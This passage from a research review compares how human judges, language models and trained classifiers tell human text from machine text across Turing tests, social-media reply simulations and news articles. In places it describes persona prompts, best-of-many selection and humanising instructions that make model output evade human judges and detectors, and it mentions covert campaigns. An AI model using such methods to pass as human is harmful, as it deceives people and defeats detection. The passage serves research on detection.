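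Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games to check whether five minutes was too short. The 205 Prolific workers who took part had to talk for fifteen minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA. LLaMa had reached 65 per cent among Prolific workers in the five-minute games, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance. Interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

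Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran still longer games, of 30 to 100 minutes, in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse than models had done in English, because it had probably been trained on less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each of 36 participants sent written questions to a person and to the model and judged their answers, while also answering someone else's questions on the same screen. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. The model passed, but with so few games, judges could still be right twice as often as wrong in the long run.

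The Finnish judges often treated colloquial language as a sign of a human. When they relied on linguistic cues, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history or tested the known limits of language models. These comparisons are tentative, because in 39 per cent of cases the two researchers at first disagreed about which strategy a judge had used.

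Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the participants' description of the experiment and had it write its own role prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out, although the researchers' program helped by telling it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

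Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts in AI or psychology, pay interrogators for correct verdicts or let them practise with feedback, and they suggest all three for future work. Expertise in the topic of conversation may also help interrogators. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the model's answers had the right facts and slang but were unconvincing on fear and the discipline of training.

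### Four kinds of judge on 500 transcripts

In a displaced Turing test, people judge a transcript of someone else's conversation. In an inverted test, which Stuart Watt proposed in 1996, a machine is the judge. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues used both in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (2025, first posted in 2024). They took 500 transcripts from an earlier test in which each interrogator had questioned one witness: a person, ELIZA, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each of 109 students judged 50 transcripts chosen at random, and GPT-4 judged the transcripts too. The researchers also used OPT-125M, a small language model, to calculate the likelihood and curvature of the witnesses' messages, and chose a threshold for each measure. DetectGPT also uses curvature.

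According to *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, the judges' accuracy was:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64.8% |
| Students reading transcripts | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 36.4% |
| Likelihood threshold | 62% |
| Curvature threshold | 69% |

Different kinds of judge agreed with each other only about as often as they would by chance. On the most convincing GPT-4 witness, the students were right 22 per cent of the time and the likelihood threshold 47.2 per cent. Because this witness was always a machine, a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 100 per cent. The gap between the students and the threshold may therefore reflect how readily each answered "machine" as well as how well each could tell machines from humans.

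The comparison has several other problems. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same transcripts they scored them on. With only one number to set and 500 transcripts, this probably added no more than a few points, but that is enough to put the curvature threshold's lead over the live interrogators in doubt. The researchers also sampled the transcripts to balance the live interrogators' verdicts on one witness, so the sampling partly determined the live accuracy for that witness. The live interrogators and the students came from different populations, so the 16-point gap between them may have nothing to do with the opportunity to ask questions. And if machines outnumbered people among the witnesses, a tendency to answer "human" would have lowered a judge's accuracy.

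In a separate trial, GPT-4 judged 50 transcripts in sequence and was right 58 per cent of the time. The students' accuracy on all witnesses was 48.6 per cent. The paper instead likens GPT-4's score to a human accuracy of 58.2 per cent, and Rathi (2025) repeated the comparison in slides for a conference talk. In the paper's own results, 58.2 per cent is the students' accuracy on human witnesses alone. The trial doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than the students, because a score from 50 transcripts has a margin of error of about 14 points.

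### A fairer comparison of live judges and readers

In 2025, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones) repeated the experiment with live interrogators and readers from the same student population. The interrogators played 616 games, 395 of them with a machine. Fifty other students then each read 50 of the transcripts, and GPT-4o judged them as well. This time the readers were right 60 per cent of the time and the live interrogators 64 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

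Readers and interrogators also gave the same verdict 68 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent in the first study. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 53 per cent of the conversations. Some witnesses misled most people in both groups. When GPT-4o played a witness who wrote informally and made spelling mistakes, readers judged it to be human 84 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for real people.

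The readers saw the answers to every question the interrogators had asked but could not ask their own, so the result does not show that questions are useless. Asking their own would have helped little if most people would have made small talk anyway. Live interrogators could also see how long a witness took to reply, though the researchers had programmed the machines to imitate human delays.

GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time, and Rathi and colleagues conclude that it was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. Their figures for each type of witness suggest another explanation. The last two columns of the table convert these figures into sensitivity (d′) and lean (c), where a positive c is a lean towards "human":

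| Judge | Human witnesses right | Machine witnesses right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Students reading transcripts | 73% | 53% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

By this rough calculation, GPT-4o could tell the witnesses apart about as well as the students could, but it answered "human" for 81 per cent of the transcripts. This bias lowered its accuracy because nearly two thirds of the witnesses were machines, and always answering "human" would have been right only 36 per cent of the time. A similar bias might explain GPT-4's 36.4 per cent in the first study, if most of the witnesses there were also machines.

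### Detectors on the GPT-4.5 transcripts

Hager and colleagues used 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each judge received both conversations from a game and had to identify the one with the human witness, so a tendency to answer "human" could not affect the score. The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector trained to recognise text from language models. It was right 89 per cent of the time with only the witnesses' messages, and 86 per cent with the interrogator's messages as well. Its accuracy was 77 per cent when it labelled conversations one at a time.

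The persona prompt lowered the accuracy of the live interrogators and the language models but hardly changed GPTZero's. The interrogators' accuracy was 40 per cent against machines with a persona and 69 per cent against the others. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96 to 59 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 93 to 58 per cent. A persona that misleads people can therefore leave statistical traces that a detector can use, even in a conversation of very short, informal messages.

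GPTZero did worst on ELIZA, which should have been the easiest witness to identify. It was right in only 59 per cent of ELIZA's games, compared with about 93 per cent across all the other machines. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA assembles its replies from fixed rules and the user's words, so they lack the patterns found in text from language models. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

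GPTZero's success also does not extend to simpler statistical methods. Hager and colleagues ran DetectGPT with OPT-125M, the same small model that Rathi and colleagues used for their curvature threshold, and it was right only 46 per cent of the time. The program just had to pick the conversation in each pair with the larger curvature score, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the result. Slang and clipped replies may lack the highly probable wording that DetectGPT detects, and the messages may be too short for such a small model to measure well.

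Word counts had exposed much of GPT-2's top-k text, but a classifier trained on the witnesses' word frequencies was no use here, scoring 47 per cent. With only 557 pairs, it had far less to learn from than the classifiers in the GPT-2 experiment. DistilBERT, a small neural network that also takes word order into account, reached 78 per cent on the full conversations after training on labelled examples from the same set.

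These results may overstate how well the best judges would do against new machines. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out after the models they judged and may have been trained on text from those models, possibly even on the conversations themselves, which Jones and Bergen released in April 2025. The transcripts also include only a few machine witnesses and a single persona, and the interrogators were trying to expose a machine, unlike people in ordinary conversations.

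### Language models as judges

Newer language models are mostly better judges. On the same pairs, GPT-3.5 was right 40 per cent of the time, GPT-4 48 per cent, GPT-5.1 up to 68 per cent and GPT-5.5 up to 76 per cent. GPT-3.5's score is too far below 50 per cent to be explained by guessing, so it was misreading the evidence. Exceptions to the trend include Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored below 50 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse with maximum reasoning (58 per cent) than with none (63 per cent).

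Models that judge conversations one at a time can still be strongly biased towards one answer. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models classified audio of spoken dialogues as human or machine and were right 45 per cent of the time on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for people. Several models labelled most dialogues as human, while another leaned towards "machine".

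A model's explanation of its verdict can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues compared the reasons judges gave with the features that predicted their choices. GPT-5's explanations were less accurate than those of the human participants. For example, its explanations listed detail and readability as signs of a machine, but it tended to attribute more detailed and readable answers to people.

Watt wanted a machine judge to make the same judgements as people, including the same mistakes, because this would suggest that it understood minds in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come closer to this than GPTZero, since the persona misled them too, though less than it misled people. But people's verdicts are not a very stable standard, because readers of the same transcript often disagreed with each other in the 2025 replication.

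### Why longer conversations do not help much

Hager and colleagues found that none of the leading judges became steadily more accurate as conversations got longer, although in theory more text from the same source should help. Their data included few very long conversations. GPTZero's accuracy stayed between 79 and 100 per cent, and people remained close to chance at most lengths. GPT-4o did worse on longer transcripts in the 2025 replication. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people choosing between group discussions by humans and by language models were right 61 per cent of the time, and length had no significant effect.

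The theory describes the best possible judge, who adds up every small difference between human and machine messages. Interrogators who rely on one or two impressions gain little from ten more messages of small talk, and a model that keeps up its persona gives them more of the evidence they are already misreading.

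## Trained classifiers as judges: six imitation tasks and social media replies

A classifier trained on labelled examples can come closer than people to this ideal judge, so some researchers have used classifiers as judges. The classifiers usually find more differences than people do, but their accuracy depends heavily on which machines' output they were trained on.

### Six tasks judged by people and classifiers

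Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, compared human judges with simple classifiers on six tasks. The machines included GPT-2, GPT-3 and several early image-recognition systems, all now obsolete. The researchers collected answers from 549 people and 26 AI models:

- **Captions:** describe an image in one sentence.
- **Word associations:** give one word in response to a cue word.
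- **Conversation:** chat by text message about a set topic, such as films or sport.
- **Object detection:** name three things in an image.
- **Colour estimation:** choose an image's dominant colour from a list of eleven.
- **Attention prediction:** produce a sequence of eye movements over an image, which the judges saw as a moving yellow circle.

Another 1,126 people then judged these answers in 25,650 trials. Each trial showed one answer or conversation, half of the answers were human, and the judges received no feedback. Zhang and colleagues summarized the verdicts in a score they call imitation detectability:

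imitation detectability = ½ × [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

Here p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges called human, and p(M|M) is the share of machine answers that they called machine-made. With equal numbers of human and machine answers, the score equals accuracy. The vision scores below come from applying the formula to the reported shares.

| Task | People: human answers right | People: machine answers right | People's score | Classifier's score |
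|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | well above people's |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Object detection | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Colour estimation | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | below people's |
| Attention prediction | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

People did only slightly better than chance on every task. They leaned towards "human" on the language tasks and eye movements, and slightly towards "machine" on objects and colours. These are average results, and they differed widely between models. Judges labelled 60 per cent of captions from the model ClipCap as machine-made, but only 37 per cent of those from BLIP, close to the 33 per cent for human captions. They were no more suspicious of the word associations from the best version of GPT-3 than of those from people.

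Most of the classifiers were support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two groups of points. For captions, each point was an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on nine tenths of a set of 2,000 human and 2,000 machine captions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every caption. The classifier did not receive the images, so it could not check whether a caption was accurate. For eye movements, the classifier received only the first ten positions where the eye stopped.

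By the rule given earlier, the classifier's 78 per cent accuracy on captions means that the total variation distance between human and machine captions was at least 0.55. The human judges' accuracy gives a lower bound of only about 0.13. Simple counts of sentence length, punctuation and parts of speech did not clearly separate human from machine answers, so the differences were not obvious.

Colour was the exception, perhaps because a single word from a list of eleven reveals little until the judge compares it with the picture. People can make that comparison at a glance, but the classifier had to learn it from a few hundred human answers.

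The conversation task produced a reversal like the one with GPT-2's top-k text. Meta's chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest model for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Judges called two copies of Blenderbot chatting with each other human 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for two people. The classifier judged one sentence at a time, so unlike the human judges, it could not use the flow of the conversation.

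Zhang and colleagues warn against making too much of the classifiers' lead, because the classifiers had learned from labelled answers and the people had not. They also trained classifiers on answers from all but one of the models and tested them on answers from the model left out. These classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than people on conversation. The word-association result also needs some caution, because some of the models had chosen their answers by finding the word nearest to the cue in a set of embeddings, and a classifier that measured distance in the same embeddings identified those answers almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues pooled the results of three classifiers to reduce this advantage, but pooling does not remove it.

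### Live questions and caption benchmarks

The judges in the conversation task read finished chats. Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and compared their answers. The app's judges were right every time, but there were only ten conversations, averaging 2.5 exchanges each. In three of them, the person pretended to be a machine while the model was open about being one. The model posed as a person in the other seven, and seven correct verdicts out of seven are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59 per cent.

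When people read finished chats by ChatGPT, which also ran on GPT-3.5, their accuracy was not statistically different from chance. The live judges may have done better partly because they could ask questions. They also compared two sources side by side, which is easier than judging one, and the sources differed in the length and timing of their replies. The model's replies sometimes even revealed that it was an AI. GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt later avoided such giveaways.

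For captions, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether good imitators did well on two standard benchmarks, BLEU and CIDEr. These measure how much a caption's word sequences overlap with captions that people wrote for the same image. GIT scored higher than BLIP on these benchmarks, but BLIP fooled people more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation is only minimally related to standard performance measures. The comparison covered just four models on one task, so it shows that the rankings can differ but gives little idea of how closely they are related in general.

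One of their examples shows how an accurate caption can differ from what a person would write. In a beach photograph, a man's head is hidden and a boy's head appears beside him. GPT-4 described a man sitting next to a child buried up to the neck in sand, while a person wrote that the man seemed to have taken off his head.

BLEU and CIDEr also measure a kind of human likeness, so the disagreement is not simply between imitation and quality. Both metrics score a caption by its similarity to what particular people wrote about the same image, whereas a human judge only has to believe that somebody could have written it. The same distinction matters for social media replies.

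### A computational Turing test

Social scientists have begun to use language models to simulate the users of a social network, for instance to try out a new way of ranking posts. For this purpose the simulated users have to write like real ones. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, argue that researchers should not rely on human judges to check this, because people overlook subtle differences and so set "a low bar". They propose an automated test with three parts:

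1. **Detectability.** A BERT classifier learns to separate a model's replies from an equal number of human messages, and the researchers then measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen. Accuracy near 50 per cent would suggest successful imitation.
2. **Similarity of meaning.** Another program turns the model's reply and the user's real reply to the same message into embeddings, a and b. Their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
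3. **Readable features.** A further classifier uses measurements that people can interpret, such as word count, emoji, sentiment and toxicity, and ranks them by how much they help it. A separate program compares how often human and machine replies use words from 194 categories, such as politics, affection and optimism.

Pagan and colleagues applied the test to nine open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The models received real messages from X, Bluesky and the politics forum on Reddit, and wrote one-sentence replies in the style of particular users. At first, the only guidance about each user was a description that ChatGPT-4o had written from the user's past posts. The BERT classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. It had the most difficulty with replies on X.

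The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Describing the user had made little difference, and had sometimes made detection slightly easier. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning the models on real replies had mixed effects. Finally, the researchers had each model write 20 replies to every message and kept the one that a separate classifier rated most likely to be human. This typically lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, and left the BERT classifier with an accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent.

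Some of the classifier's early success may have come from the instructions, which told the models to reply in one sentence. The human messages were a random sample, and the paper does not describe matching them for length. Word count was one of the more useful features on Bluesky and Reddit. Giving the models examples of the user's replies would have reduced such differences, so the classifier's accuracy after optimisation is better evidence than its early success that the models write differently from people.

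### Politeness gives models away

Toxicity was one of the most useful features for nearly every model. Human and machine replies also differed in their use of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism. *The Collective Turing Test*, which shares an author with the computational test, interprets the toxicity result as showing that assistants use much less abusive language than people. Political arguments on social media are often hostile, while developers train assistants to be polite. Prompting a model to write like an angry user therefore conflicts with much of its training.

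A separate dataset supports the same conclusion. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's replies to political posts on X and asked it to write the next one. Its replies were more positive than the real ones and joined more clauses with conjunctions.

After Pagan and colleagues improved the prompts, hashtags and emoji became less useful for detecting machine replies on X, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Toxicity moved up the ranking on X and Reddit, but the ranking only compares features with one another, so toxicity could have risen because other differences shrank, not because the models became more polite. Many differences in emotional language did shrink. On X, the number of word categories that often differed between human and machine replies fell from about 15–20 to 7,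 and the remaining differences involved only three of the nine models.

### Base models and instruction tuning

Pagan and colleagues also found that base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. A base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it to follow requests and often includes training on people's preferences. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that this tuning also changes how the model writes.

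The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect of the nine models. But only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B appeared in both base and instruction-tuned forms, and the two Mistral models came from different releases. The other comparisons therefore mix the effect of instruction tuning with differences between model families.

Studies of other kinds of text support the finding. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that models differ from people in grammar and rhetorical style, that instruction-tuned models differ more than base models, and that larger models show the same differences. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote news text with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models or journalists. Human news writing had hardly changed over the same period. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested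 seven instruction-tuned models on five kinds of writing, and none reproduced the human mix of linguistic features, even with three human examples in the prompt. These results fit Yuan and colleagues' argument that preference training makes some human-like answers too common.

For *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Llama-3-8B continue human sentences. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave the base model's text an average 97 per cent probability of being human, compared with 30 per cent for the instruction-tuned model's.

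The base model's text can still be distinguished from human writing. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained a detector on output from a base model and seven variants of it, and the detector was right 97.3 per cent of the time on the base model's text and up to 100 per cent on the others. Commercial detectors probably struggle with base-model text because they have been trained mainly on text from assistants, which most people use. Like ELIZA's replies, base-model text lacks the patterns these detectors rely on, but a detector trained on it can learn other patterns.

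Better prompts may reduce the remaining differences. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models without instruction tuning can write text very close to a person's own when the prompt contains that person's past conversations. But the evidence is perplexity, and two sets of texts can be equally predictable and still differ in other ways. Recent base models are also an imperfect comparison, because their training data may include text from other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used an older base model, davinci-002, partly to avoid this.

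Instruction tuning may also explain why fine-tuning had mixed effects in the computational Turing test. Fine-tuning helped most with instruction-tuned models and made some base models easier to detect. Münker and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples, which made its replies clearly harder to detect. They trained a classifier to sort English replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed items and false alarms, was 0.80 for prompted replies but 0.64 for fine-tuned ones. Training on real posts may partly undo assistant habits, which base models don't have.

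### Sounding human and giving the same reply

The prompts that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to the real replies. Median similarity fell by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the platform. Pagan and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and saying what the real person said.

They looked for the same trade-off among the 20 candidate replies to each message. In one version, they kept the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply. In the other, they kept the one that a classifier rated most human. The table gives the median similarity to the real replies:

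| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one reply | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Improved prompt, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Improved prompt, most human-sounding of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The two methods usually chose different replies, but these figures don't show that the goals conflict. With 20 candidates, the methods would agree on the best reply 5 per cent of the time by chance, and less often if human-sounding replies tended to be further from the real reply in meaning. They agreed 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Choosing the closest reply in meaning also did not generally make detection easier, and it sometimes made it harder. Among these candidates, sounding human and matching the real reply therefore look nearly unrelated. A single reply out of 20 is unlikely to be best at both, but a larger set might contain some that do well on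 both.

The drop in similarity after the prompts changed is better evidence of a conflict. A user's old posts may draw the model towards the user's favourite subjects and away from the message it has to answer. But the drop was small, and a humanlike reply can still get a low similarity score, because two people may say quite different things in answer to the same post. Pagan and colleagues do not report how similar two people's replies would be, so it is unclear how high a perfect imitator should score.

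### Is human judgement too low a bar?

Pagan and colleagues did not show their replies to human judges. They cite other work, including *The Collective Turing Test*, as evidence that people miss the differences. In that experiment, 203 people each compared about six pairs of Reddit discussions. Each pair had a real discussion and a version in which GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had rewritten every comment. The usernames, the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment stayed the same. The models received only a short prompt, with no personas or examples.

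People picked the human discussion in 66 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o and 56 per cent with Llama. They were wrong 39 per cent of the time overall, and the paper counts this as a pass for the models because it exceeds 30 per cent. That threshold comes from Turing's forecast about the year 2000, which he did not mean as a definition of success. An overall accuracy of 61 per cent over 1,205 verdicts is clearly better than chance, so the models as a group would have failed by Jones and Bergen's criterion.

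Some people noticed features that the classifiers also used. The paper analyses the explanations of the 58 participants who got at least 80 per cent of their pairs right. More than four fifths of the explanations mentioned style, including formal wording, politeness and a lack of slang or typing errors, and about half mentioned content, such as users who agreed too readily. These participants may not have been unusually good judges, because about 50 of the 203 would have scored that well by luck if all had the same 61 per cent chance of being right on each pair.

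The comparison with the classifier's 85 per cent is loose in any case, because the Reddit discussions covered everyday topics such as food and sport, while the computational test used political replies from mostly smaller models. Eight of the nine models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, was no harder to detect than the others, but none of the nine was among the leading models even in 2025.

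A closer comparison comes from Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, who gave machine-made tweets to both people and classifiers. Their models wrote about controversial topics such as abortion and Brexit, either as released or after fine-tuning on 2,000 real tweets. The researchers then trained a RoBERTa classifier separately on the output of each model. They also tried GPTZero without any extra training. The table gives accuracy on tweets from the released model, followed by accuracy on tweets from the fine-tuned one:

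| Model | RoBERTa classifier | GPTZero | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99% → 84% | 82% → 50% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% → 80% | 91% → 50% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | almost 100% → 74% | 97% → 50% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | almost 100% → 72% | 95% → 49% | 61% → 54% |

These results support the claim that people overlook real differences. On tweets from the released GPT-4o, people were right 61 per cent of the time, while the trained classifier was almost perfect. After fine-tuning, people were close to chance, but the classifier was still right 72 per cent of the time.

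A classifier's success also depends heavily on its training data. A RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets from the released GPT-4o was right only 50.5 per cent of the time on tweets from the fine-tuned version, slightly below the accuracy of the human judges. Someone who runs a covert campaign with a private fine-tuned model will not supply labelled examples, so the 72 per cent is weak evidence of how easily a social network could catch them. Pagan and colleagues likewise trained their classifier on each model's own output. This is reasonable for a researcher checking a simulation, who has as much of the model's output as they need, but it does not show that a detector would recognise the same replies on a real platform.

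The tweet results qualify another conclusion of Pagan and colleagues, that larger models are no better at sounding human. The trained classifier detected all four models in the table almost equally easily as released, but the larger ones were harder to detect after fine-tuning. Larger models may therefore imitate people better once trained on suitable examples, even if their usual style hides this ability.

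Both human judges and classifiers can overrate an imitation. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), which compares ways of building simulated social networks, measures realism only by a BERT classifier's accuracy and treats discussions that are harder to detect as more realistic. Low accuracy could also mean that the classifier was too weak or had learned from unsuitable examples. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* recommends retraining the classifier after every change to the generator. Otherwise, the generator could learn to avoid the patterns that one classifier detects but still produce text that a newly trained classifier would detect.

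## Articles and stories: untrained readers, frequent users of language models and detectors

Most of the people in these comparisons were students or crowd workers who had not been chosen for their skill at recognising machine text. Such readers often do little better than guess when they judge articles. A few people who write and edit with language models have matched one of the best commercial detectors on the same articles.

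### Untrained readers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 crowd workers five passages each from stories, local news or recipes, all a little over 100 words long. Workers who compared GPT-2's text with human text were right 57.9 per cent of the time. Those who compared GPT-3's text with human text were right 49.9 per cent of the time and called about two thirds of all passages human. They still marked about half of their verdicts "definitely".

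The workers' explanations mentioned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, nearly twice as often as meaning. Some workers took spelling mistakes or a formal tone as signs of a machine, while others took them as signs of a person.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of quick training on another 1,170 workers. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and to ignore grammar and style. A second group judged three practice passages one at a time and saw the answers, and a third compared three pairs of passages. Judging single passages worked best, but raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. The gain was largest for stories, perhaps because the examples showed workers that a machine could write something creative.

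Articles from newer models are no easier to identify. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news articles and could not reliably distinguish those written by humans from those written by six language models.

### Shared rules of thumb

People can score 50 per cent by guessing or by following rules that are partly right and partly wrong. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022; journal version 2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found evidence of such rules. The texts were short personal profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance site Guru, along with imitations by versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 fine-tuned on real profiles. In the three main experiments, 4,000 people were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Neither a bonus for high scores nor immediate feedback on each verdict made them more accurate.

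Yet the readers agreed with one another more often than if they had been guessing. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.07. Since the verdicts were split almost evenly, two readers of the same profile agreed about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The effect is small, but it shows the readers were responding to the same features of the text.

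To identify these features, Jakesch and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the readers' verdicts and another to the true sources:

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | a machine | machine profiles |
| Repetition | a machine | machine profiles |
| Conversational words | a human | human profiles |
| Grammatical errors | a machine | human profiles |
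| Unusual word pairs | a machine | human profiles |
| Long words | a machine | human profiles |
| Contractions | a human | machine profiles |
| "You" and similar pronouns | a machine | neither |
| "I" and similar pronouns, family words, swear words, a focus on the past, spontaneous-sounding words, greater length | a human | neither |

The readers also gave too little weight to their best clue, repetition. It raised the odds that a profile was machine-made by 47 per cent, but raised the odds that readers would call it machine-made by only 8 per cent.

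Readers could notice useful differences when they were not thinking about authorship. Another 1,300 people marked profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical without judging who wrote them. Classifying a profile as machine-made if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for readers who judged authorship directly. Some of the improvement may come from combining two or three people's answers about each profile.

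A generator can exploit the readers' rules without becoming any better at writing. Jakesch and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They trained programs to predict whether readers would call a profile human. The programs were right about 58 per cent of the time on profiles they had not seen.
2. They generated a large number of new profiles with the same language models as before.
3. They kept the fifth that the programs rated most likely to seem human, and showed a random sample of these to new readers.

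The new readers called 65.7 per cent of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.6 per cent of ordinary machine profiles and 51.7 per cent of profiles written by people. One selected profile, supposedly by a freelancer looking for clients, begins by mentioning three children and two grandchildren.

Pagan and colleagues used a similar selection step to make replies harder for a classifier to detect. Selecting text that seems human to readers could instead make it easier to detect. For example, contractions made a profile seem more human but were more common in the machine profiles. Jakesch and colleagues did not test the selected profiles with a detector, but they suggested giving AI systems a recognisable "accent" that readers would correctly associate with a machine.

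### Five practised readers and 300 articles

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) looked for the best human judges instead of average ones. The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. The judges read the articles in five batches of 60, half human-written and half machine-written, without seeing the titles. They gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation for each article, and received no feedback.

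GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch. Four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 57 per cent of them, but also flagged about 52 per cent of the human articles as machine-written. Five readers who often used the models for writing or editing caught 93 per cent and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent. The articles were much longer than Clark and colleagues' passages, but both groups read the same articles, so length cannot explain the gap between them.

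Only the five practised readers judged the other batches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine articles in the second, and GPT-4o wrote and then paraphrased those in the third. The last two batches used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, first with the ordinary prompt and then with instructions for sounding human ("humanised"). The table shows the percentage of machine articles that each judge or detector caught, the percentage of human articles it wrongly flagged, and its total errors:

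| Judge or detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised | Human articles flagged | Errors in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Reader 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 7 | 15 |
| Reader 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 | 12 | 36 |
| Reader 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 64 |
| Reader 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 13 |
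| Reader 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 1 | 12 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 5 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 97 | 100 | 77 | 47 | 1 | 25 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 97 | 57 | 87 | 23 | 2 | 44 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 93 | 60 | 73 | 7 | 1 | 52 |

(The last two columns add up the results of the five batches. The paper's own overall figures for GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT do not match its batch results.)

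Pangram is a commercial classifier, and the version shown here was trained to recognise humanised text. Binoculars is a free detector that compares how two language models predict a text. Pangram made fewer errors than any individual reader. The majority vote made one error and Pangram made five, but that difference is too small to show which is better.

The vote did so well because the readers seldom made the same mistake. If five people had these readers' individual error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, at least three would be wrong on only one or two articles in 300. Combining several detectors might help similarly if their mistakes also differed.

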